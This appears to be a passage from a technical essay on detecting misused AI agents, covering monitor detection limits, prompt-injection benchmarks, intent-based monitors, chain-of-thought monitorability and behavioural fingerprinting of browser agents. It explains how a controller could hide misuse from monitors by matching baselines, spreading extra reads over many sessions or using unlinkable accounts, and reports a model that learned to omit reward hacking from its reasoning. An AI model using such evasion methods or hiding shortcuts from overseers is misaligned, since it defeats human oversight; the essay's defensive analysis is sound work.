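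### Rules that the adversary knows

Many monitors compare behaviour with a fixed baseline, and people adapt to fixed rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

In their model, one player publishes a rule f that gives each set of features x a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The other player then changes x to whichever y gives the highest value of:

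f(y) − c(x, y)

The term c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected player changes its features to an accepted set if that costs less than 2, and otherwise leaves them alone.

The best defence is to set the threshold high enough to allow for gaming. If admission is worth $200 to a family and each book costs $2, the family will buy almost 100 books if it has to. A school that wants children from homes with at least 150 books should therefore set its threshold just under 250. Families with fewer than 150 won't find it worthwhile to reach the threshold. Families with 150 will, but they now have to buy nearly 100 more books to get in.

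A controller who knows a monitor's baseline will probably change any feature when the access is worth the effort. The timing of calls, their order and the wording of the agent's reasons take almost no effort to change. It is much harder to change what data the agent uses or where that data ends up, because doing so may defeat the hidden purpose. A baseline built on features that are easy to change can look accurate on past sessions but fail once controllers respond to it.

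Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could freely change the number of words or capital letters, but would lose revenue by removing a link or phone number. Their classifier, which took these costs into account, outperformed a standard one once spammers adapted even slightly, and still did so when the assumed costs were substantially wrong. However, the study simulated the adaptation with a formula, and real spammers might find changes that the formula leaves out.

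Keeping the rule secret helps only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that its details may leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. The reasons auto mode gives for blocking a call also reveal something about which calls it allows.

No known method efficiently finds the best rule in every case. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for simple costs, like the price of books, where each state has a fixed cost however one reaches it. For more complicated costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that no small change would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These are worst-case results, so a company may still find a good rule for its own agents.

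### A limit on any monitor

After the controller has made every change worth making, disguised sessions may still differ slightly from legitimate ones. The size of that difference limits how well even the best monitor can tell them apart.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of everything the monitor observes in legitimate sessions, and P₁ the distribution in disguised ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

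TV(P₀, P₁) = max over events A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The monitor raising a flag is one such event. Its probability is the detection rate under P₁ and the false positive rate under P₀, so:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) derives the same bound for monitors that look for failing agents, and notes that the bound covers all the monitor's evidence, including any reference records. A better model reading the same evidence is subject to the same bound.

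If the distance is 0.05 and the company accepts a 1% false positive rate, the monitor can catch at most 6% of disguised sessions. A flag is then at most six times as likely in a disguised session as in a legitimate one, so by Bayes' rule it raises a 0.1% probability of misuse to at most about 0.6%. A 6% detection rate might still deter a controller with a lot to lose. If the access is worth 50 and the penalty for getting caught is 1,000, the average penalty of 60 exceeds the gain. But the company would have to confirm the misuse after each flag, and nearly all flags would be false.

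The actual detection rate can be far below the limit. The invented figures below also have a total variation distance of 0.05.

| Invoice lines the agent reads | Share of legitimate sessions | Share of disguised sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 70% | 65% |
| Some | 25% | 27% |
| Many | 5% | 8% |

Flagging every session in the last two rows would catch 35% of disguised sessions, but also flag 30% of legitimate ones. To keep false positives at 1%, the best the monitor can do is flag a random fifth of the sessions in the last row, which would catch only 1.6% of disguised sessions.

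In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) states the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of legitimate cases that the monitor lets through. Balanced accuracy can be at most ½ + ½ · TV. Xu measured how close nine language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, come to this limit when deciding whether an assistant has revealed another customer's data.

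When leaked values were indistinguishable from legitimate ones, all nine models scored about 50%, which is the best possible result. When the leak was obvious, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models to check whether the value suited the field closed most of the gap. Newer models may not need this instruction, but they would still score 50% on cases where the values are indistinguishable.

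Better evidence can raise the limit. Xu ran the same request again with the other customers' data changed, then had the models compare the two answers under an explicit rule. Their accuracy reached 90%, compared with 50.4% when they were asked to imagine the second run. For the finance agent, the company could give a second agent only the declared purpose and compare the two agents' ledger queries.

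But honest runs also differ from each other. Xu's models flagged 75.7% of clean cases when they treated any difference between two answers as suspicious. When they compared only the field the user had asked about, they caught 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. A company comparing two finance agents would have to choose in advance which differences matter, and a controller who knew that choice could adapt to it.

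### Evidence from many sessions

A difference that is too small to detect in one session may become visible over hundreds. The usual way to track this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P₀ ‖ P₁) = Σ P₀(x) · ln[P₀(x) / P₁(x)]

This is the average evidence that a legitimate session provides against the hypothesis that it is disguised, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Likelihood ratios from independent sessions multiply, so their logarithms add, and n sessions have a divergence of nD. Pinsker's inequality turns this back into a limit on the total variation distance over all n sessions:

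TVₙ ≤ √(nD / 2)

Suppose that honest sessions read about 10,000 invoice lines each, following a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 1,000, and that disguised sessions read δ more lines on average. For two bell curves with the same spread, D is δ² / (2σ²), which gives:

TVₙ ≤ δ · √n / (2σ)

The distance over all n sessions stays at or below 0.05 if δ is no more than 100 / √n.

| Number of sessions | Extra lines per session | Total extra lines |
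|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The total the controller can hide grows with √n, where n is the number of sessions, so 100 times as many sessions let it hide only ten times as much. This square-root law holds because the evidence from each session is proportional to the square of δ, the amount taken per session. If the controller halves δ, each session produces a quarter of the evidence, so it can continue for four times as many sessions and take twice as much in total.

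Pinsker's inequality proves that this much can stay hidden, but not that more would be detected. A monitor that adds up the lines across sessions can detect more. The total excess grows in proportion to the number of sessions, n, while random variation in the total grows only with √n, so any fixed excess per session eventually stands out. If the controller takes 100 extra lines every session, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate needs about 1,600 sessions to have a 95% chance of noticing. An agent that runs 50 times a day would reach that number in about a month, but one that writes a weekly summary would take about 30 years. In either case, the controller would have about 160,000 extra lines by then.

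The square-root law comes from research on hidden messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves that a sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a noisy channel, while an observer trying to detect the message does hardly better than guessing. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) derives the same rate in a different way.

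The hidden total in the example is also proportional to σ. If the company standardised the task so that honest sessions varied by 100 lines instead of 1,000, the controller could hide only a tenth as much. But the law doesn't limit how valuable the hidden lines are, and a controller who needs the price of one product may need only one extra line.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the adversary knows the baseline, that the sessions are independent and that the monitor can link them to one controller.

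A controller who doesn't know the baseline has to guess how much variation will pass as normal. In the 2012 proof, a sender who doesn't know the observer's noise level can guarantee concealment only if the total hidden grows more slowly than √n. This uncertainty helps the company more against outsiders than against an employee who has seen a year of its reports.

The monitor may not have the baseline either. According to Xu, detecting behaviour at a distance of ε from normal takes on the order of 1/ε² observations when normal behaviour is known, or about 400 when ε is 0.05. If the monitor must learn normal behaviour from samples, and sessions can take 10,000 distinguishable forms, Xu's formulas give about 40,000. A new agent doing varied work may never produce that many sessions.

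A controller that knows the baseline perfectly may even be able to match it exactly. D is then zero and further sessions add no evidence, so the hidden total can grow in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the square-root law is not universal, since some models of hidden messages allow this proportional growth. The rate still has a ceiling. For hidden messages, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives it as the entropy of normal output, which measures how unpredictable that output is. Standardising the task makes normal output more predictable and so lowers this ceiling, which helps even against exact imitation.

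The law also fails, to the company's advantage, if some disguised sessions contain behaviour that never occurs in legitimate ones. If 5% of disguised sessions contain it, the monitor has a 95% chance of detecting it at least once within 59 disguised sessions, with no false positives.

Sessions are often not independent. For example, a busy quarter might make every finance agent read more lines for weeks. If the correlation between any two sessions is 0.1, the monitor can estimate the average from a hundred sessions only about as precisely as from nine independent ones, and more sessions can never make the estimate more precise than ten independent ones would. The hidden total can then grow almost in proportion to n again. Comparing agents that did similar work in the same week would remove some of this shared variation.

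Dependence between sessions can also expose a controller. Ten sessions may each look ordinary but together cover every supplier exactly once, a pattern that only a monitor that keeps records across sessions can detect. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which attackers spread their work over a series of code changes. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes reduced the attackers' evasion rate from 93% to 47%.

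This accumulation doesn't happen if the monitor can't link a controller's sessions, for instance because the controller uses many accounts or several people's agents share a password. The monitor then has to judge each session alone, and each can carry 100 extra lines at a distance of 0.05. Over 10,000 sessions, that makes a million lines instead of 10,000. The company might notice that its agents were reading more overall, but not which controller was responsible. An identity check that is easy for someone who needs one account and hard for someone who wants a hundred would be a signal in Spence's sense, and would make it harder for a controller to start again with a clean record.

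## Tests of monitors that compare an agent's actions with its purpose

The overlap between honest and disguised sessions limits what any monitor can detect, but only testing can show how well a particular monitor works. Researchers have mostly tested monitors in which a language model reads an agent's trajectory and compares it with a description of what the agent should be doing, called the reference. The reference may be the user's request or a standing description of the agent's role.

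The choice matters most when the user is dishonest, because an agent that complies with an improper request does what the user asked but acts outside its role.

### Comparing actions with the user's request

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor whose only requirement is that everything the agent does must contribute to something the user asked for. They built it to stop indirect prompt injection, including planted instructions that look harmless.

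A language model keeps a list of the tasks the user has set. It then goes through the rest of the conversation, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and the text that tools return, and picks out anything that directs the agent to act. It scores each of these instructions, e, from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each user task, t, and adds up the scores:

C(e) = Σ c(e, t)

If the total is zero, or below a small threshold, the monitor treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks misaligned tool calls, warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. For a request to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free would score highly because it is a necessary step. For a request to share a project budget, searching recent files would get a medium score because they are a reasonable place to look for it.

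This makes Task Shield likely to allow any action with a plausible connection to the task. Reading every invoice line contributes something to a cash summary, so the finance agent's query would probably pass, even if the controller also wants the lines for another purpose. Task Shield doesn't check whether account totals would have been enough.

Jia and colleagues tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a simulated environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for studying prompt injection. Its first version has four settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The 97 user tasks include paying a bill from a file, and the attackers' goals include sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals within each setting gives 629 security cases. After each run, a program checks the environment to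 see, for example, whether the money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues used a program rather than a language model to judge the outcome because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it.

With no defence, the strongest attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against an agent running on GPT-4o. Task Shield cut this to 2.1%. It also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The monitor did worst in the banking setting, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded.

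These are large improvements, but the attacks were fairly easy to detect. Most of the planted instructions were unrelated to the user's task, and the attackers did not adapt the wording to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defence against one particular attack is easy to build, and that a fair test needs attackers who adapt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield may be vulnerable to such attackers.

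A user's request doesn't always specify what the task includes. When a user says "complete my to-do list", the agent can legitimately take its instructions from the list. If the list includes paying the electricity bill, doing so serves the request even though the user never mentioned the bill, and the monitor has little basis for judging whether each entry is genuine.

AlignmentCheck also uses the user's goal as its reference, according to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues developed it as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source security toolkit that Meta uses in production. Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* explains that AlignmentCheck audits the agent's written reasoning for signs that a planted instruction has redirected the agent's plans.

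### Comparing actions with the agent's role

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers proposed a different reference for judging an agent's actions. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) use a language model to combine the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration into an Intent Profile. The profile keeps the priority order of Microsoft's earlier ranking but leaves out the user's request, because the monitor has to judge that request against the profile.

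The profile has five parts, shown here with invented entries for the finance agent.

| Part | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, expected outcomes and success criteria | Give the finance director an accurate weekly view of cash |
| Function | Permitted tasks and workflows | Read balances, reconcile them and write a summary |
| Tools | Permitted tools and the conditions on their use | Send email only to the finance department |
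| Data | Permitted sources and limits on how the agent may use them | Read invoice lines only to explain a discrepancy |
| Boundaries | Prohibited behaviour, and when to refuse or escalate | Never disclose supplier prices |

Copty and colleagues define intent drift as behaviour that departs from this profile. They write C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 if the agent's action aₜ at step t, in its context hₜ, is consistent with the profile P, and 0 if it isn't. For a trajectory τ:

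Drift(τ, P) ⇔ C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0 for at least one step t

One inconsistent step is therefore enough to count as drift. An attempted attack doesn't count unless it changes what the agent does. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice and the finance agent ignores it, the agent has preserved its intent.

Copty and colleagues' definition of intent drift is stricter than a permission check because it counts an authorised tool call as drift if the call serves a purpose outside the agent's mission. But their function C depends only on the action, its context and the profile, so a session in which every step fits the profile contains no intent drift, whatever its controller wants.

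The definition also assumes a perfect judge of consistency. Copty and colleagues don't claim to have one, so they tested how well language models approximate it.

### Does a profile help to classify requests?

Their first experiment covered requests that an agent has not yet acted on. A classifier had to put each one into one of four classes:

- Benign requests fit the agent's profile.
- Out-of-scope requests fall outside the profile, but the user isn't trying to misuse the agent.
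- Abusive requests deliberately try to use the agent for something else, without an explicit aim of breaching security.
- Malicious requests have such an aim, for example stealing data or overriding the agent's instructions.

Copty and colleagues fixed the agent, the action and the correct label for each sample in advance, so that a language model would not decide the right answers. GPT-5.4 then wrote matching policies, configurations and conversations, and a second model, MAI-Thinking-1, checked the results. Of 1,000 candidates, 887 passed, covering 35 agents. The researchers reviewed 100 of the passing samples by hand and agreed with 98 of the labels.

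A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the classifying. It always received the request, the conversation so far and any tool responses, but the information about the agent varied. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

| Information about the agent | Benign | Out-of-scope | Abusive | Malicious | Macro-F1 |
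|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% | 43% |
| Original policies and configuration | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| Intent Profile | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% | 79% |

Giving the classifier the original documents barely helped, but giving it a profile extracted from them raised macro-F1 by 34 points. Resampling the agents gave a 95% confidence interval of 29.5 to 39 points, so a few unusual agents probably don't explain the gain. Much of the gain came from out-of-scope requests, which the classifier usually labelled benign when it had only the original documents.

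The profile lowered the detection rate for abusive requests by about 16 percentage points, but the classifier labelled the requests it missed as out-of-scope or malicious, not benign. A company that blocks abusive, out-of-scope and malicious requests would therefore lose little protection.

I put less weight on the exact size of the gain because MAI-Thinking-1 both extracted the profiles and checked the samples. The samples that passed may be ones whose labels are unusually easy to recover from its profiles.

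The more important limitation for the question of evasion is that Copty and colleagues rejected any sample that did not contain enough evidence for its label. This is sensible for a benchmark, since it is unfair to mark a classifier down on a case nobody could solve. But it also means that the text of every abusive or malicious sample should contain evidence of its purpose. The benchmark would exclude a manager who asks for salary figures under a perfectly believable pretext.

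In a related experiment, Copty and colleagues used the profile to rewrite or block requests before they reached the agent. A language model simulated the agent's responses, and another judged whether the agent had fulfilled legitimate requests and refused the rest. The average success rate across the four classes of request rose from 69% without protection to 85% with the profile. DataFilter, an existing tool that strips planted instructions from text, reached 78%. The profile's advantage was largest for out-of-scope requests, which came from people who had asked the wrong agent. It succeeded on 85% of these, compared with 67% for DataFilter. Both methods succeeded on 66% of malicious requests.

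### Detecting attacks in completed trajectories

For their second experiment, Copty and colleagues used a later version of AgentDojo. They ran its four agents on GPT-4o without a defence and attacked them with eleven automated techniques. This produced 10,536 usable trajectories, of which 10,439 contained an attack and 97 did not. The attack succeeded in 2,480 trajectories.

A monitor had to flag those 2,480 and clear the other 8,056, which included 7,959 failed attacks. It therefore had to determine whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, not just spot hostile text. AgentDojo's programs inspected the environment to determine the correct answers.

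All four monitors ran on GPT-4o and received the same record: the user's request, the tool calls in order, the tool outputs, the changes to the environment and the final answer. One received only this record, another also received the agent's configuration, and a third received the record and the Intent Profile. The fourth was AlignmentCheck, which Copty and colleagues modified to produce a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

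| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 11.5% |
| With configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 13.0% |
| With Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 9.1% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 1.2% |

Precision, detection rate and false positive rate are for a fixed threshold of 0.5. The false positive rates are calculated from the other figures. For example, the profile-based monitor caught 93.3% of the 2,480 successful attacks, or about 2,314. These made up 75.9% of its flags, so about 735 other flags were false, which is 9.1% of the 8,056 trajectories it should not have flagged.

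The profile-based monitor had the best AUROC, but at this threshold AlignmentCheck looks like the better choice for most companies. It missed slightly more attacks but raised about an eighth as many false alarms.

AlignmentCheck's lower AUROC comes from the attacks it missed. For both sets of figures to hold, it must on average have rated those attacks as safer than roughly nine in ten of the runs it correctly cleared, in which the attack had failed. Lowering the threshold a little would therefore catch few of them.

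The threshold of 0.5 is also somewhat arbitrary, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for different monitors. Copty and colleagues report that the profile-based monitor did better at most thresholds and was particularly strong at low false positive rates. A stricter threshold might remove many of its false alarms. A company would need to set each monitor's threshold using its own agents' work before choosing between them.

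### What happens when attacks are rare

Nearly a quarter of the trajectories in this experiment were successful attacks, far more than a company would hope to see. Suppose instead that only one trajectory in 10,000 is illegitimate, and that both monitors have the same detection and false positive rates as in the test.

| For every 10,000 trajectories | With Intent Profile | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|
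| Correct alerts | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| False alerts | About 910 | About 120 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 130 |

The profile-based monitor's precision falls from 75.9% to about 0.1%, although the monitor has not changed. Whether such low precision is tolerable depends on what a review costs. With the figures used earlier for Fearon's model, alerts are worth reviewing only if at least one in 250 is correct. AlignmentCheck's alerts would meet that standard, but the profile-based monitor's would not.

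Requiring both monitors to flag a trajectory would raise the share of alerts that are correct, to about 7% if their false alarms were independent. The false alarms are probably not independent, because both monitors used the same model to read the same record and would tend to make the same mistakes.

A monitor that catches 93% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its alerts to be correct. The experiment was too small to establish a rate that low. A monitor that flagged none of the 8,056 trajectories could still have a true false positive rate of up to 0.037%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the trajectories are independent, but they came from four agents doing the same tasks repeatedly.

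These figures illustrate the effect of attacks being rare and do not predict how many alerts a company would get. Almost 99% of the trajectories that the monitors should have cleared were failed attacks. Each of these contains a hostile instruction, and the agent may have taken a step or two towards following it, so the trajectory resembles a successful attack far more than an ordinary cash summary does. Both monitors might raise many fewer false alarms on ordinary work.

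But there were only 97 benign runs, too few to confirm this. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 3% on such work, or 300 false alerts in every 10,000 trajectories. Real work also includes badly worded requests, changes of plan and overeager agents, which could each raise the rate. A company can measure its own false positive rate by running the monitor silently on a few weeks of routine sessions and reviewing a sample of the alerts.

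### Adversaries that the tests leave out

None of the attackers in the AgentDojo experiment were trying to get past a monitor. Copty and colleagues generated the trajectories with no defence in place and gave them to the monitors afterwards. The detection rates of 91% and 93% therefore apply to attackers who do not try to fit the agent's profile or the user's request. Help Net Security reports in *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* that defences of this general kind can fail under targeted pressure and are better treated as early detectors than as fail-safes.

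Copty and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the agent's general purpose and its tools. The adversary may be a user or someone who controls content the agent reads, but cannot change the agent's configuration, the company's policies, the monitor or how the profile is made. AgentDojo covers only adversaries who control content, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy. Only the benchmark that language models wrote includes dishonest users.

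These assumptions exclude a dishonest controller. Copty and colleagues assume that all three sources of the profile are authentic and uncompromised. One of those sources is the developer's configuration, which the controller writes in the finance example. But a configuration, like a signed declaration, can be authentic and still hide the agent's real purpose.

The order of priority between the sources provides some protection, because the configuration cannot authorise anything that organisational policy or the agent's role prohibits. However, it can fill in what they leave open. If company policy restricts supplier prices to the finance department, the profile should keep that rule regardless of what the controller writes. If the policy doesn't cover prices, the controller can describe a weekly supplier comparison as part of the agent's normal work. The monitor would then treat collecting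 prices as expected behaviour, and might flag a run that left it out.

The profile is therefore only as independent of the controller as the policies behind it are. A company that uses one should have somebody other than the controller write the role description, and should review changes to an agent's configuration as carefully as requests for new permissions. Both steps reduce the controller's influence over the standard the monitor applies to the agent, though neither reveals the controller's purpose.

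*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, defines intent drift in a way that does cover the dishonest controller. Drift is a mismatch between the task description that an agent submits and what the agent is actually trying to do. For example, an agent might declare "data analysis" while its code also searches for passwords. This definition is much closer to the idea of a hidden purpose, but drift of this kind is also harder to detect. No general procedure can predict what arbitrary code will do, so analysing the code in advance cannot rule out a mismatch. The proposal therefore concentrates on limiting what an agent with an undeclared aim can do.

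A controller who documents a theft as routine work causes drift under the *AgenticOS* definition but not under the Microsoft definition. However, a monitor has no reliable way to measure that drift.

### Written reasoning as a signal

When two purposes lead to the same actions, an agent's written reasons may still differ. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the finance agent writes that it needs supplier prices for a file it has been told not to mention, the monitor has less to infer from the ledger query.

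Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model's written reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, gives earlier evidence for this from a monitor that looked for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The monitor was far more effective when it read the model's reasoning than when it read only the actions and outputs. A weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one, o3-mini.

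Designers disagree about whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning. AlignmentCheck reads it, while Anthropic withholds it from auto mode's reviewer. Both choices are defensible, because reasoning is valuable evidence unless something pushes the model to write it to suit the monitor, and training can do this unintentionally.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at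 the start and 64% at the end.

Terms associated with shortcuts also became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Training penalised reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, and the model could have learned to produce less of it without planning to deceive anyone.

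Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a similar problem can arise even if training never scores the reasoning. Suppose that an agent earns a reward for completing its task and pays a penalty whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Breaking the rule pays on average if:

extra reward > detection rate × penalty

If a violation earns an extra reward of 50 and carries a penalty of 200 that is applied 20% of the time, the average penalty is only 40, so training favours the violation. Further training may teach the agent which violations the monitor misses, which lowers the detection rate and therefore the average penalty. Baum argues that the same incentives favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent reasons its way around a rule. This is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, and training would stop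 favouring violations if the detection rate or penalty were high enough. Still, it is a good reason for a company not to train an agent against the monitor it relies on to catch misuse.

In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

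Most companies buy their models from a developer and cannot inspect the training. They can still run a version of Google's measurement by giving an agent tasks with tempting shortcuts, checking its actions to see which ones it takes, and counting how many of those it omits from its reasoning. A low count would justify some confidence in what the agent writes about its own aims, but not in what it writes about its controller's aims.

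## Tests of mouse, typing and timing signals

A website has no access to a visiting agent's written reasoning or instructions. It can record only what happens on its own pages, such as where the visitor clicks, how it types and how long it pauses between actions. In studies by several research groups in 2026, these signals often identified an agent almost perfectly under controlled conditions, but nobody tested whether they could also reveal the purpose of a visit.

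### How a website learns to recognise an agent

The site adds a small script to each page. The script records the time of each key press, key release, pointer movement and scroll, and sends this record to the site's server. Another program reduces each session to features, which are numbers such as the average gap between keystrokes. A classifier then learns which combinations of features go with which kind of visitor, using sessions where the site's owner already knows the kind.

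*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) followed this procedure with seven browsing agents (AI agents that operate a web browser), including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers built a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 undergraduates provided another 546 sessions. Every visitor had a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced each record.

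The researchers calculated 50 behavioural features for each session. They also collected a browser fingerprint, a set of 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size and installed fonts. They trained the classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

The students moved the pointer along a continuous path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. Some agents pasted their text, and three others typed it with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. These gaps were much shorter and more regular than the students'.

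With behavioural features alone, the classifier's average F1 across the seven agents and the human group was 99.9%, or about one mistake in 1,500 test sessions. Browser fingerprints alone gave only 82%, mainly because several agents had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same computer. Performance fell when the researchers tested the classifier on a task they had left out of training.

| Task used for testing | Behaviour only | Behaviour and browser fingerprint |
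|---|---|---|
| All three, also used in training | 99.9% | 100% |
| Forum, new to the classifier | 80% | 93% |
| Shopping, new to the classifier | 74% | 97% |
| Flight booking, new to the classifier | 63% | 97% |

These lower scores show that the classifier had partly learned what each agent looks like during a particular task, so a site with many kinds of page would need training data from most kinds. The scores do not measure how many agents passed as people, because they also fall when the classifier confuses one agent with another.

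The perfect score in the first row also doesn't rule out false alarms, because only about 109 of the test sessions were human. Even with no mistakes in those sessions, the true rate at which the classifier mistakes people for agents could be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. On a site with 100,000 human visits a day, that would mean up to 2,700 false alarms daily. The students were also a narrow sample of the public, and someone who uses a screen reader or a password manager may type and click quite differently.

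Wang and colleagues then switched on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. These fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, whereas FP-Agent detected all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent because its classifier had trained on about 800 sessions from each of those agents and would have no category for an eighth agent. The researchers also did not test Cloudflare's paid detection. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it from how it identifies itself rather than from its behaviour.

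Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested a system named MARK on six agents and 30 people. Each agent made 30 runs through seven test pages, and each person made one. Here too, the classifier identified every session correctly when it used behavioural features. Network signals could not reliably separate the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, but mouse and keyboard patterns could.

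Thirty human sessions are too few to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 10%. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that MARK would treat two agents as the same if they had identical underlying systems and made decisions in the same way. They discuss what it would take for an adversary to imitate a person, but leave testing this to later work.

### Recognising the model behind an agent

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked whether a website can identify which language model is driving a visitor already known to be an agent. They ran 14 models through the same agent software, which showed each model screenshots of the page and carried out the clicks and keystrokes it chose. The models worked on four sets of tasks, two on Wikipedia and two on Amazon.

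The paper's headline F1 score of up to 96% is for one of the most recognisable models. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The strongest clues were how long a model waited before acting and how much that wait varied. The average score rose with the number of recorded events, from 27% after ten to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

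The classifier did much worse when test conditions differed from training conditions. The comparison between two kinds of agent software included only six of the models, so random guessing scores higher in the last two rows.

| What changed after training | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (14 models) | 73–79% | 7% |
| The task, on the same website | 41–56% | 7% |
| The website | 26–30% | 7% |
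| Nothing (6 models) | 80–83% | 17% |
| The agent software | 10–21% | 17% |

The classifier lost nearly all of its performance when the agent software changed. Training it on sessions from both kinds of software brought performance back to between 74% and 81%. The original classifier had therefore learned how a model behaves in a particular program rather than a trait the model shows in every program.

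Lugoloobi and colleagues also left each model out of training in turn to test whether the classifier could detect that it was new. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models, which is better than guessing but too weak for a decision about access. It reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks but only 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite on another, even though Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when it was included in training. A value below 0.5 means that the classifier usually scored the unknown model's sessions as more familiar than those of models in its training data. This is a serious weakness because an adversary can choose a model and software that the site has never encountered.

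A script that accurately recognises agents can help a site protect itself from them. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a hostile site could also use this recognition to choose planted instructions that work against the visiting model.

### Disguise and retraining

Most of these agents were not trying to hide. To test a disguise, Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions. A classifier trained on ordinary sessions became much less accurate, but it largely recovered after retraining on delayed sessions, by relying less on timing and more on what the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. Adding a fixed browsing procedure to every model's instructions had a similar effect. In that experiment, F1 on one set of shopping tasks fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining.

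Retraining the classifier took about three seconds, and a third of the available sessions was enough for nearly the best performance. Labelling the sessions is harder. The researchers knew which model had produced each disguised session because they had created those sessions themselves. A website that meets a new disguise must first notice it and then work out which past sessions involved it. Until then, its classifier may show no sign of a problem.

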